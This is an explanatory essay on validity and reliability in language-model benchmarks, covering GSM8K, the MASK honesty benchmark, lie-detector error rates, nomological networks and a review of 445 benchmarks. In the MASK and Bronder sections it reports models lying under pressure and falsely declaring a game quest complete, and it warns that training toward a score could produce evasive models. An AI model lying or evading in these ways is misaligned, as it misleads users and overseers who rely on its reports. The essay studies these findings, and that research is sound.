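# Measurement validity in tests of language model behaviour and model explanations

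## What does it mean for a test to be valid?

A test of a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of questions or tasks, a rule for marking the answers, and a score. People usually treat the score as evidence about something else, such as whether the model can reason or whether it tells the truth. Validity is the degree to which that evidence supports the conclusion they draw. Psychologists and educational researchers developed most of the theory in the twentieth century for intelligence tests, school examinations and personality questionnaires, and people who test AI systems have more recently adopted it.

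On the prevailing view, validity is a property of the conclusions drawn from a test, not of the test itself. A rival theory ties validity to whether the trait being measured exists and produces the scores. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) stated the prevailing view in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) quote this passage in *Measurement to Meaning*, a paper on evaluating AI, and give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Its success is fair evidence that it would also answer textbook questions in linear algebra correctly, but poor evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert, because human reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems barely test.

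### Construct, operationalisation, score and claim

GSM8K is a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) made up of grade-school math word problems. An invented item in the same style is "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left?" The model writes out an answer, and a program compares the final number with the stored solution, 22. The model gets credit only if the two numbers match, a rule called exact match.

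*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes GSM8K as intended to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Reasoning is a construct, a property that nobody can observe directly and that has to be inferred from what the model does. The word problems and the exact-match rule together are its operationalisation, the concrete procedure that stands in for the construct. The percentage of correct answers is the score, and the claim "this model is good at reasoning" goes well beyond it.

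Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they question its use as a measure of logical reasoning. A model must also read the problem correctly and do the arithmetic, so it can reason well and still get the answer wrong because of a multiplication error. The original GSM8K paper addressed this by giving its model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would rather have the model submit a mathematical expression for the scoring program to evaluate, so that scores do not depend on which models were given a calculator. They also point to significant drops in performance on newly written questions of the same kind. The likely cause is contamination, meaning that the models' training text included the test items or close variants of them, which would let a model remember an answer without reasoning its way to it.

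Salaudeen and colleagues use the word "criterion" only for something that can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook. A claim that a model will do about as well on more word problems concerns a criterion and needs little more than a fair sample of problems. A claim about reasoning concerns a construct and needs much more, starting with a definition of reasoning. According to *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, machine learning researchers often appear to skip the definition and go straight from a loose concept to a measuring instrument. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to write down the definition beforehand, including what it leaves out.

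### Reliability

Reliability is how far repeated or equivalent measurements agree, and it needs to be established before anyone asks what a score means. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) describes Tim Clifford, a respected New York City teacher whose effectiveness a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A teacher with over 26 years' experience does not change that much in a year, so the scores can hardly have reflected his teaching.

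The problem is common with language models because they usually pick each word partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) had one model play each of four text-adventure games ten times under fixed settings. In three of the games, the model's verdict on how its quest had gone varied between runs. A researcher who ran each game only once could have mistaken a chance result for a stable tendency.

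A reliable test can still fail to measure what it is meant to measure. Suppose a company tests honesty by asking a model, in twenty different wordings, whether it ever lies, and awards a point for each "no". One model scores 20 on Monday and again on Friday. A second model gets the same scores, although its owner has trained it to deny faults in the products it sells and to describe itself as truthful. The scores are consistent, but they measure how a model describes itself, so a claim about honesty based on them would be invalid.

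Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. The twenty wordings are variations of a single method, so agreement among them would show reliability rather than validity.

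### The kinds of validity, tried on a test of honesty

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious attempt to measure honesty. Each of the benchmark's roughly 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The testers ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions if it is of the yes-or-no kind, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. Separately, they give the model a prompt with a motive for saying something false, such as a request to write a press statement for someone whom the truth would embarrass. A second language model works out what each answer implies about the proposition, and ordinary code compares the results. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, but an evasive answer does not. The honesty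 score is 100% minus the percentage of lies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, lied on 26.6% of the examples, so it scored 73.4%. The test's validity depends on whether that score shows how honest the model was.

Content validity concerns whether the items cover all relevant parts of the construct and nothing else. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of situation in MASK: widely known facts, facts that the model has received in private instructions, doubling down on an earlier falsehood, invented statistics, drafts that already contain falsehoods and need continuing, and requests for disinformation. These cover a decent range of outright falsehoods. Ren and colleagues deliberately leave out lies of omission, so a model that kept quiet about a product recall would not score worse. They also avoid subjective or widely debated matters.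 The score therefore bears on whether a model misstates checkable facts under pressure.

Criterion validity is agreement with an accepted outside standard. Psychologists call it concurrent validity when the standard is available at the time of the test and predictive validity when it comes later. For honesty, such a standard is hard to find. One could follow models in ordinary use and count the lies that are discovered, but this would miss the successful ones. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their automatic pipeline agreed with them 86.4% of the time. This checks the marking, but not whether the marks measure honesty. They also report that models tended to admit their lies when asked, but a model suspected of lying is a questionable source for checking a test of honesty. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar problem in psychiatry. If a psychologist checks a test of "compulsive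 rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, and the psychiatrist has rated a patient as rigid partly for straightening a desk blotter, the ratings may be no better than the test.

When there is no trusted standard to check a test against, researchers can compare imperfect measures with each other. Convergent validity means that a test's scores agree with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity means that they differ from measures of other constructs. Campbell and Fiske give an example from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of a child's honesty correlated .74 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation) with their ratings of the child's courtesy, but only .12 with a word-association test of honesty. The word-association test had a reliability of only .38, which would lower any correlation, but not enough to explain the .12. The ratings evidently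 reflected mostly classmates' general impressions of one another.

MASK needs to measure honesty separately from knowledge. A model with more knowledge will make fewer false statements, so it may look more honest on a test that checks its statements against the facts. MASK instead checks them against the model's own beliefs, so a false statement counts as honest if the model believes it. Across 27 models, factual accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of .87), while honesty fell (−.60). This is good evidence that the honesty score isn't just measuring knowledge, but it could still be measuring something else. For example, larger models might be better at complying with the pressure prompt. Convergent evidence would require giving the same models an honesty test of a quite different design.

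External validity is whether a result holds outside the conditions of the test. Ren and colleagues avoided placeholder names such as "John Doe" and "ABC Company" in their prompts, because a model might treat a prompt with such names as an exercise in which nobody gets deceived. Even so, a short written scenario differs from weeks of work for a real employer.

Consequential validity concerns the effects of interpreting and using a test, and theorists dispute whether it is part of validity at all. Ren and colleagues' test does not count evasions as lies, so a model that dodged every awkward question would score 100%, and a developer who trained models to raise the score could end up with evasive ones. Ren and colleagues report evasions separately, which helps readers who look beyond the main score.

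Construct validity is the overall judgement of how far all this evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 73.4%, the evidence supports a claim about explicit falsehoods in written scenarios reasonably well, but calling the model "fairly honest" would require more evidence.

### Two ways for a test to go wrong

Most of the complaints above are instances of two faults that Messick's 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* described for tests of every kind. One of them, construct underrepresentation, means that the test misses part of the construct, as MASK misses lies of omission. Automatic marking encourages this fault because, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns, it draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can score.

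Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in test scores caused by something other than the construct being measured. It can make a test too hard, as when poor readers lose marks on a science exam because the questions are written in difficult prose, even though they know the science. It can also make a test too easy, as when some pupils have already seen the passage in a reading test. GSM8K may have both problems, since arithmetic slips can lower a model's score and contamination can raise it. Whether an influence is irrelevant depends on the claim being made from the scores. For example, reading skill is irrelevant to a claim about logical reasoning but relevant to a claim about solving word problems.

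Bronder's experiment shows how much an irrelevant factor, in this case the set of available answers, can change a test's results. A model explores a game world on a limited budget and then reports the status of its quest. Only the game software holds the true status. In the first series of games, the model could declare the quest complete or unreachable, and it made one of these strong claims in 38 of 40 games. In the second series, which used identical copies of the same four worlds, it could also answer "incomplete", and strong claims fell to 7 of 40. Declarations of "complete", which are always false because the game ends as soon as the quest is completed, fell from 22 to 7.

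The model was the same throughout, so someone who tested one model with two options and a rival with three might well have reported a difference in honesty. The experiment covers only one model in one game. Bronder also changed the instructions to the helper model that translates the player's prose into verdicts, telling it to prefer the weaker claim when in doubt, so the drop should be attributed to both changes together. This matters little for the general worry, since evaluators make such choices all the time and seldom report them as choices.

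### From four types to seven aspects

The terms for different kinds of validity date from the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association was deciding what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. The committee distinguished predictive, concurrent, content and construct validity. Construct validity was a new concept, which Cronbach and Meehl explained in an article. They argued that it matters whenever no criterion or agreed body of content fully defines the quality being tested.

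Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support the claim that the test predicts sweating. The claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs other kinds of evidence, because the test might instead measure something else, such as academic ambition. In the example, scores also correlate .68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition explanation. Cronbach and Meehl called the expected relations between a construct, other constructs and observations its nomological network. Salaudeen and colleagues think AI constructs need an explicit network of this kind and do not yet have one.

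Campbell and Fiske created a standard design for comparing measures. They pointed out that every test combines a trait with a method, and that either can affect the scores. To separate the two effects, they proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table.

By 1995 the usual scheme had narrowed to content, criterion and construct validity, and Messick objected that testers treated the three as interchangeable. He treated all validity as construct validity and distinguished six aspects of it. Jacobs and Wallach, writing for computer scientists, kept reliability separate and named seven aspects of construct validity. The two lists overlap, but their items don't match one to one.

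| Messick's aspect | What it concerns | Nearest in Jacobs and Wallach |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Tasks are relevant to the construct and represent it fairly | Content validity |
| Substantive | Test takers really use the mental processes that theory assumes | None |
| Structural | The scoring combines parts in the way the construct does | Structural validity, a part of content validity |
| Generalizability | Scores carry over to other tasks, groups, settings and occasions | Test–retest reliability, in part |
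| External | Scores relate as expected to other measures and to criteria | Convergent, discriminant, predictive and hypothesis validity |
| Consequential | Effects of interpreting and using the scores | Consequential validity |

Hypothesis validity, in the fifth row, means that the scores support interesting hypotheses about the construct. Jacobs and Wallach's remaining aspect is face validity, or whether the results look plausible, which they call a "sniff test". The words "external" and "substantive" in the table can be confusing. External validity, as defined above, falls under generalizability, not under Messick's external aspect. Jacobs and Wallach use "substantive validity" for the part of content validity that concerns whether the measure includes the right observable properties. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) applies the same seven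 aspects to generative AI and extends content validity to the definition, which should capture the most important parts of the everyday concept.

### The error rates of a yes-or-no test

Some tests give a yes-or-no answer instead of a score, such as whether a statement is a lie. We check such a test against a criterion by counting its errors. For example, a hypothetical lie detector might classify 1,000 statements, of which 100 are lies.

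| | Lie | Honest statement |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 80 | 90 |
| Detector passes it | 20 | 810 |

The true positive rate is the share of lies that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of honest statements that it flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 89%, lower than the 90% a detector would reach by never flagging anything.

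Balanced accuracy removes this distortion by averaging the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed. In this example it is 85%, the average of 80% and 90%, and the detector that never flags anything gets 50%.

Most detectors produce a score, such as a degree of suspicion, and somebody chooses the threshold above which it counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold flags more lies but also more honest statements. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement, with ties counting half. A coin-flipping detector has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Because the AUROC pools all thresholds, a detector can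 have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold that keeps false positives low enough for a particular user.

In the table, 80 of the 170 flagged statements are lies, so the chance that a flagged statement is a lie is 47%. None of the rates above gives this chance. If only one statement in a thousand were a lie, a detector with the same rates would be right about fewer than one in a hundred of the statements it flagged.

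The dispute over COMPAS, software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending for US courts, was about this distinction. Jacobs and Wallach recount that journalists found COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to prove correct for both groups. Both claims can be true, and when the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ, a system like COMPAS cannot treat the groups equally by both standards. Northpointe had also defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Police miss some crimes and arrest some innocent people, so even a score that predicted these arrests perfectly would not have measured crime perfectly. The lie detector's table has the same weakness, because someone first had to decide which 100 statements were lies.

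## Does a valid test need the measured trait to exist in the model?

Psychologists disagree about whether a test can be valid if the trait it is meant to measure doesn't exist. The question can seem academic for tests of people, since most of us assume that something about good reasoners explains why they reason well, even if nobody can say exactly what. That assumption is much less safe for a language model, which might solve logic puzzles using hundreds of unrelated shortcuts.

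Suppose a developer gives 200 logic puzzles to forty language models and wants to use the scores to measure reasoning. Three accounts of construct validity differ on whether that would be valid and what evidence the developer would need.

### Networks, arguments and causes

On Cronbach and Meehl's nomological account, a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to things that people can observe, which together form a nomological network. The developer would have to write down these relations for reasoning. For instance, models that solve the puzzles should also be good at planning, and their scores shouldn't depend on how much trivia they know. The more of these predictions come true, and the more varied they are, the better the case for reading the scores as measures of reasoning.

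Besides correlations, Cronbach and Meehl suggest watching how people arrive at their answers, because a low score on a mathematics test means something different if most of the errors come from misreading the questions. The effects of coaching are also evidence. If coaching raises pupils' test scores and also improves their schoolwork, that supports the test as a measure of intellectual functioning, but if it raises only the scores, the test is a poor measure. The developer could run the same check by training a model on similar puzzles and testing whether it improves at other kinds of reasoning task.

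A test's users also have to agree on the network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't.

The inferential account, which Messick proposed and the measurement theorist Michael Kane refined, starts from what someone wants to conclude from a score or do with it. If the developer wants to use the puzzles to choose a model for checking insurance claims, they must give evidence that the puzzles are a fair sample of their kind, that the marking is right, and that skill at puzzles carries over to long, untidy documents. Messick would also have them consider the social consequences of using the scores. Using the same scores for another purpose would need a different argument.

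The causal account has the strictest requirement that the trait exist. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. The developer would need evidence that language models differ in reasoning ability and that these differences produce the differences in their scores. On this account, validity is a property that a test either has or lacks, and it is separate from how precisely the test measures the attribute. *Rethinking psychological measurement* (Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues) defends a later concept of validity that is also causal and confined to measurement.

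A causal theorist won't accept a correlation as proof that a test is valid. For example, louder thunder usually comes with brighter lightning, so a light meter's readings might track the loudness of thunder very closely. The meter still doesn't measure loudness, because loudness has no effect on it.

Cronbach and Meehl describe a construct as a postulated attribute that people assume test performance reflects. They don't treat constructs as fictions, but their account lets research begin before anyone knows whether the assumption is true. In their example, people first judged heat by touch, then came to trust the thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch and gave more regular results, such as steadier melting points. An explanation in terms of moving particles came later. A causal theorist would say that the thermometer had been valid all along, whereas Cronbach and Meehl wanted to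 explain how anyone could have had good grounds for thinking so.

### Freiesleben's network for reasoning

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that the nomological account suits current research on language models best. He objects to the causal account because nobody has made clear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving like something that reasons. Causal theorists could reply that benchmarks therefore don't measure capabilities at all. Freiesleben thinks this is too restrictive, because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do. Causal theorists could also identify the capability with the behaviour. But success on one set of tasks doesn't cause success on another, so this leaves only a pattern of statistical relations,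 which the nomological account already provides.

He objects that the inferential account covers so much, including the ethics of using a test, that it gives little help in working out what reasoning is. Kane himself accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network behind them. Freiesleben also mentions a proposal to treat the three accounts as complementary, citing Kane and Hood (2009, *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*). Under this proposal, networks supply the theory, inferential arguments deal with practical use, and causal interpretations are added where the evidence allows.

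Freiesleben's example is a three-level network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which many psychologists regard as the best supported model of human mental abilities. The bottom level contains narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence. The middle level contains broad capabilities, including reasoning, working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and processing speed. The top level is a general factor, often called *g*, which accounts for the tendency of people who do well in one capability to do well in others.

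A researcher who adopts this network would build a benchmark for each reasoning task. One item might ask for the next number after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, with 21 as the only correct answer. The items must represent the task fairly, and two independently built benchmarks of sequence continuation should give similar results. If someone plans to use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, the researcher should check that models with higher scores fill them in better. Published intelligence tests for people can guide the design, though contamination is a risk.

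The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores. The researcher compares it with scores for other capabilities across many models. In Freiesleben's example, the reasoning score should correlate positively with working memory and not at all with emotional intelligence. If the results match, the benchmark measures reasoning relative to that network of predicted correlations.

Freiesleben describes this procedure but does not carry it out, and the prediction about emotional intelligence looks problematic. If a general factor raises all the capabilities in the theory, a capability uncorrelated with reasoning must fall outside the theory. Models trained with more computation also tend to improve at many things at once, which could make two benchmarks correlate positively even if the abilities behind them are largely unrelated.

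### Can a network pick out a real trait?

Borsboom and colleagues object that a network gives a word a meaning without attaching it to anything in the world. Suppose a network defines reasoning as whatever correlates with working memory and is independent of emotional intelligence. Familiarity with the format of logic puzzles might fit that definition equally well. Freiesleben quotes their judgement that few, if any, theoretical terms in psychology have a network that identifies them unambiguously.

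He first answers that research using language models suggests the relations between terms are enough to characterise the terms for many practical purposes. This doesn't answer the objection, since a fictional detective can also be characterised in great detail. His second answer is better. Psychologists' networks are thin partly because it's hard to test the same people on many constructs, whereas a researcher can easily run the same language model through many benchmarks.

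But more benchmarks will help only if the rival explanations predict different results on them. The forty models in the developer's study may also share much of their training text, and some may be versions of one another, so they may provide less independent evidence than forty unrelated test takers. An experiment like the coaching one seems more promising. If familiarity with the format explains the puzzle scores, practice on the puzzles should raise those scores without improving other kinds of reasoning.

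Psychologists don't have a long record of success with nomological networks. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, reports that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to use them to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Schimmack wants psychologists to follow that advice. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* instead recommends moving away from nomological networks and judging theories by how well they explain.

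Freiesleben concedes that agreement with a network doesn't prove causation. He argues that agreement is still a necessary condition, because a real causal structure would produce systematic correlations among its effects. That holds only if the test takers differ in the trait being measured. A ruler can accurately measure ten rods of equal length, but the readings will show no correlations. Similarly, a benchmark might measure a real ability and show no correlations among models that all have about the same amount of it.

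### Looking for causes inside the model

A causal theorist could instead look for the trait directly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, can sometimes find an internal component, alter it and watch the behaviour change. The causal account requires this sort of evidence. Freiesleben replies that the results mostly concern narrow matters, such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or the addition of numbers. He would want to see a robust link between internal structures and the whole pattern of behaviour that people associate with a complex capability.

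For the 200 puzzles, researchers might show such a link by finding a similar mechanism in several models and weakening it. If scores on the puzzles, number sequences and planning problems all fell while scores on spelling and general knowledge stayed the same, that would be much stronger evidence than a correlation. Freiesleben's argument doesn't rule this out. He objects to the evidence available when he wrote, so his objection will be weaker if interpretability researchers produce such results.

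But they might find a separate mechanism for each task. Then the reasoning score would resemble socioeconomic status, an index that researchers build for convenience from facts they choose, such as income, education and neighbourhood. A person's socioeconomic status doesn't cause their salary, so a causal theorist would say that the index measures nothing beyond those facts.

Freiesleben's weighted average of task scores also looks a lot like an index. That is fine for a compact description of what a model can do, but it is a problem for anyone who claims that a model solved the puzzles because of its reasoning ability, since an average of results can't cause those results.

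### Borrowing a theory of human abilities

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes people, and Freiesleben admits that reasoning may have a different place among language models' capabilities. He still starts with the theory because it is mature and well supported, and because people who read that a model "can reason" will take the word in its human sense. Basing the network on human abilities keeps the technical meaning close to that sense.

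The data can conflict with the theory. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that some models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, although the theory about humans links the two. One such model wouldn't refute the correlation, just as one tall, thin person doesn't refute the correlation between height and weight. But if many models showed this pattern, the researcher would have to doubt either the benchmarks or the theory.

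Freiesleben would usually doubt the benchmarks first, because machine learning researchers are still learning how to validate them. But Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to blame a test instead of the theory only when extensive and varied evidence supports the theory. The evidence for the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory comes from people, so it is a good reason to trust the theory about people but a much weaker reason to dismiss language model results that conflict with it.

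Changing the theory also has a drawback, because altering a network in effect redefines the construct, as Cronbach and Meehl point out. They require fresh data to test the new version. If researchers cut the link between reasoning and working memory to suit language models, "reasoning" will no longer mean quite what it means for people, and they will lose some of the shared meaning that made the human theory attractive. They should disclose this whenever they report a score.

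### From a loose concept to a score

All of this assumes that someone has defined "reasoning". Political scientists face the same problem with words like "democracy", and in 2001 Robert Adcock and David Collier described how to get from such a word to a score. They start with a background concept, the broad range of meanings people give the word. Researchers turn this into a systematised concept, an explicit definition for their purpose, then choose indicators for it and use those to score particular cases.

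Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply this scheme to generative AI. Their four levels, which *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* lists under slightly different names, might look like this for the developer's puzzles:

| Level | Contents | The puzzle test |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people associate with the word | Logic, planning, weighing evidence, common sense |
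| Systematised concept | An explicit definition | Drawing the conclusions that follow from stated premises, without outside knowledge |
| Measurement instrument (indicators) | The items and the marking rule | 200 puzzles about invented creatures, with one point for each correct conclusion |
| Instance-level measurements (scores) | Results for particular cases | One point for a model's answer to puzzle 14 |

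Separating the levels makes it easier to see what a disagreement is about. A judge who can't program might still object that the definition of good reasoning should include noticing when the premises don't settle a question. A programmer might find that the marking software rejects correct answers in unusual wording, which is a fault in the instrument rather than the definition. Wallach and colleagues see this separation as one of the framework's main benefits because it lets people with different expertise take part in debates about concepts.

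Salaudeen and colleagues welcome the scheme but think defining a single concept isn't enough without a nomological network around it. They allow that concepts like reasoning may be conventions that help people agree on what they're talking about, or real properties of AI systems that research might discover. A tester can therefore use either framework without first settling whether the trait exists.

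### Starting from the claim

Wallach and colleagues start with a concept and work towards a test. Salaudeen and colleagues often start with a test result and ask what claims it can support, because people other than those who build a benchmark usually draw conclusions from it too. They ask whether a claim is about a criterion, which one can measure directly, or about a construct. They also ask whether the test measured the same thing the claim is about and, if not, whether the result supports the claim directly or only through an intermediate construct.

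In their olympiad example, the system solves 15 of 20 problems. Models can now solve much harder problems, but the same reasoning applies at any difficulty. If someone claims only that the system can solve about three-quarters of such problems, the test directly measures what they claim, so a fair sample and similar conditions are enough to support it.

A claim that the system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook involves a different criterion. The claim is plausible because olympiad problems and textbook questions call for some of the same techniques. A simple check is to give both sets of problems to a range of systems and see whether success on one predicts success on the other. If it does, the olympiad score is valid for predicting textbook performance, even if nobody can agree on what "mathematical reasoning" is. Without textbook results to compare, a researcher would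 have to infer textbook performance from mathematical reasoning, and would need evidence that the olympiad problems measure it.

The claim that the system has reached the reasoning level of a human expert is about a construct, so no single set of correct answers can settle it. Salaudeen and colleagues would want the test to reflect the different skills that make up reasoning, and its scores to agree with other measures, such as experts' assessments. The scores should also have little to do with memorisation or verbal fluency. Twenty olympiad problems can't provide all this evidence, and harder mathematics problems wouldn't supply what is missing.

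So the textbook claim can be valid whether or not the system has a trait called reasoning. The claim about human experts requires the trait to exist if it means that the system succeeds because it has the ability that experts have, since that is a claim about causes. If it means only that the system performs like an expert across a wide range of reasoning tasks, someone can defend it with a good network and many test results.

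## Do benchmarks cover what they claim to measure?

The claim that a model reasons well across a wide range of tasks depends on which tasks the test includes. Content validity is the extent to which those tasks cover that range, and testers can examine much of it before a model answers any questions.

Sireci and Faulkner-Bond (2014) write in *Validity evidence based on test content* that a test should have a well-defined domain, items that together represent all of it, items that are each relevant to it, and a sound process for writing and checking them. Educational testers usually ask a panel of subject experts to judge whether a test meets these criteria. For example, each expert might sort the items of a mathematics test by the topic they seem to measure. By one rule of thumb, testers accept an item if seven out of ten experts agree that it fits its intended target.

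### The steps of a content argument

Suppose someone wants to know how well language models multiply. They first define the phenomenon, say as exact multiplication of positive whole numbers without a calculator. Second, they list its parts. Longer numbers need more carrying, so each combination of lengths can be a separate part. Third, they define the space of possible items, which for multiplication can be counted. There are 81 pairs of one-digit numbers (leaving out zero), 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, and so on.

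The fourth step is to sample from that space. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors in small models, uses every pair in the three smallest size classes and random samples of 1,000 or 3,000 pairs from each of the four larger ones, for a total of 16,991 problems. Three-digit by four-digit problems make up more than four-fifths of the possible problems in the seven classes, but only about 6% of the problems used. A single average would therefore mostly reflect performance on small numbers, so separate scores for each size are more informative.

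The last step is to remove demands unrelated to the skill being tested. Some models write large numbers with commas, which the scoring program in *Close enough?* accepts because a comma isn't a multiplication error. Word problems like those in GSM8K would also test reading and reasoning, so the benchmark in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) uses multiplication alone. It separately varies how long the numbers are and how many of their digits are zeros.

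Multiplication is an unusually easy case. Nobody can count all possible reasoning problems or medical consultations, so for most constructs the tester has to divide the domain by judgement and sample from each part. People choosing among existing benchmarks can at least look at the items. *BenchBrowser* (2026) presents a tool that searches many benchmarks for items relevant to a user's intended application, so the user can see which parts of the application the items don't cover.

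### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers take such steps. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and selected the 2,189 that had "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to narrow these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445.

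Each paper had a primary reviewer, who answered a long list of questions about its definitions, tasks, scoring and claims. For a random sample of 46 papers, a second reviewer answered the same questions independently. Their agreement averaged .524, which is moderate on a scale where 0 is the level expected from random answers and 1 is perfect, but it varied widely between questions.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks | Agreement between reviewers |
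|---|---|---|
| The authors define the phenomenon | 78.2% | .073 |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition | .317 |
| The authors use convenience sampling | 12.3% exclusively, another 27.0% in part | .122 |
| The authors use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | Not reported |
| The authors offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | .305 |

Convenience sampling means taking whatever items are easy to get, such as questions from an existing exam. To some extent, 39.3% of the benchmarks relied on it, but in their recommendations Bean and colleagues mention only the 27.0%, as though it were the total. They also describe the 47.8% there as a share of all benchmarks, although in their results it is a share of the definitions. This second error makes little difference, because their full counts list 225 contested phenomena, about half of the 445 benchmarks.

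The low agreement is a more serious problem. When two reviewers judged whether a paper defined its phenomenon at all, they agreed on 54% of the papers, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. That is too little agreement to conclude that about a fifth of benchmarks have no definition. Many papers probably say something about their phenomenon that one expert accepts as a definition and another doesn't, which would be a weakness in the benchmarks as well as in the review. The sampling figures are not much more reliable, because the two reviewers' lists of sampling methods hardly overlapped for more than four in ten of the papers that two people read.

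The 53.4% figure is also generous because it includes authors who argue for their benchmark's validity by noting that its tasks come from real programming work, or by suggesting that its design captures what users want. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar phenomena, which is closer to what Campbell and Fiske would have asked for. The 16.0% figure matters to anyone who reads a ranking, because without an estimate of uncertainty a reader can't tell whether a model ranks higher because it is better or by chance.

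The review ends with 2024, so it omits benchmarks from the past two years. It also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review and tests published only in specialist journals, where many medical tests probably appear. The automatic screening may have missed some relevant papers too. In a trial on 50 papers, GPT-4o mini kept eight of the nine relevant ones, but nine papers are too few to estimate how many it missed among thousands.

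### Calculator-free problems and large numbers

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure only that, build a representative set of items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. Each of the eight recommendations comes with a checklist, and benchmark makers can publish their answers as an appendix, with reasons for anything they skipped.

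Bean and colleagues explain why items should be representative using the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest whose problems many AI developers use as a benchmark. The Mathematical Association of America describes it as 15 questions in three hours, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999 and no calculators. Writers of such questions choose numbers that students can manage by hand. Bean and colleagues argue that success on these questions would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle.

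A model's accuracy at arithmetic with long numbers depends heavily on how much reasoning it can write out before answering. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, gave eight models multiplication problems with numbers of up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use any tools. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, got 97.8% exactly right with the most reasoning and 14.2% with the least. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 42.2% even with a large reasoning allowance. Scores on problems with tidy numbers would show little of these differences.

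*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a worse result. The strongest models scored above 50% on multiplication up to eight digits, but every model failed at fifteen. This is easier to reconcile with Kreitner and colleagues' finding given that they averaged over short and long numbers, while *Beyond Accuracy* gives a separate result for each length. The models, and how much reasoning they were allowed, may also have differed.

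Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, tried to repair the AIME benchmark by keeping its problems and changing the numbers. They did this for 25 of the 30 problems from 2025, with up to five versions of each. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored 93.4% on the originals and 87.0% on average across the versions, and it solved every version of a problem 76.7% of the time. The drop to 87.0% is better evidence that the original score was too high than the 76.7% figure is, because a model with a 95% chance on each of five versions would get all five right only about 77% of the time. The other three leading models in the study fell by similar amounts. Yao and colleagues attribute such drops partly to contamination.

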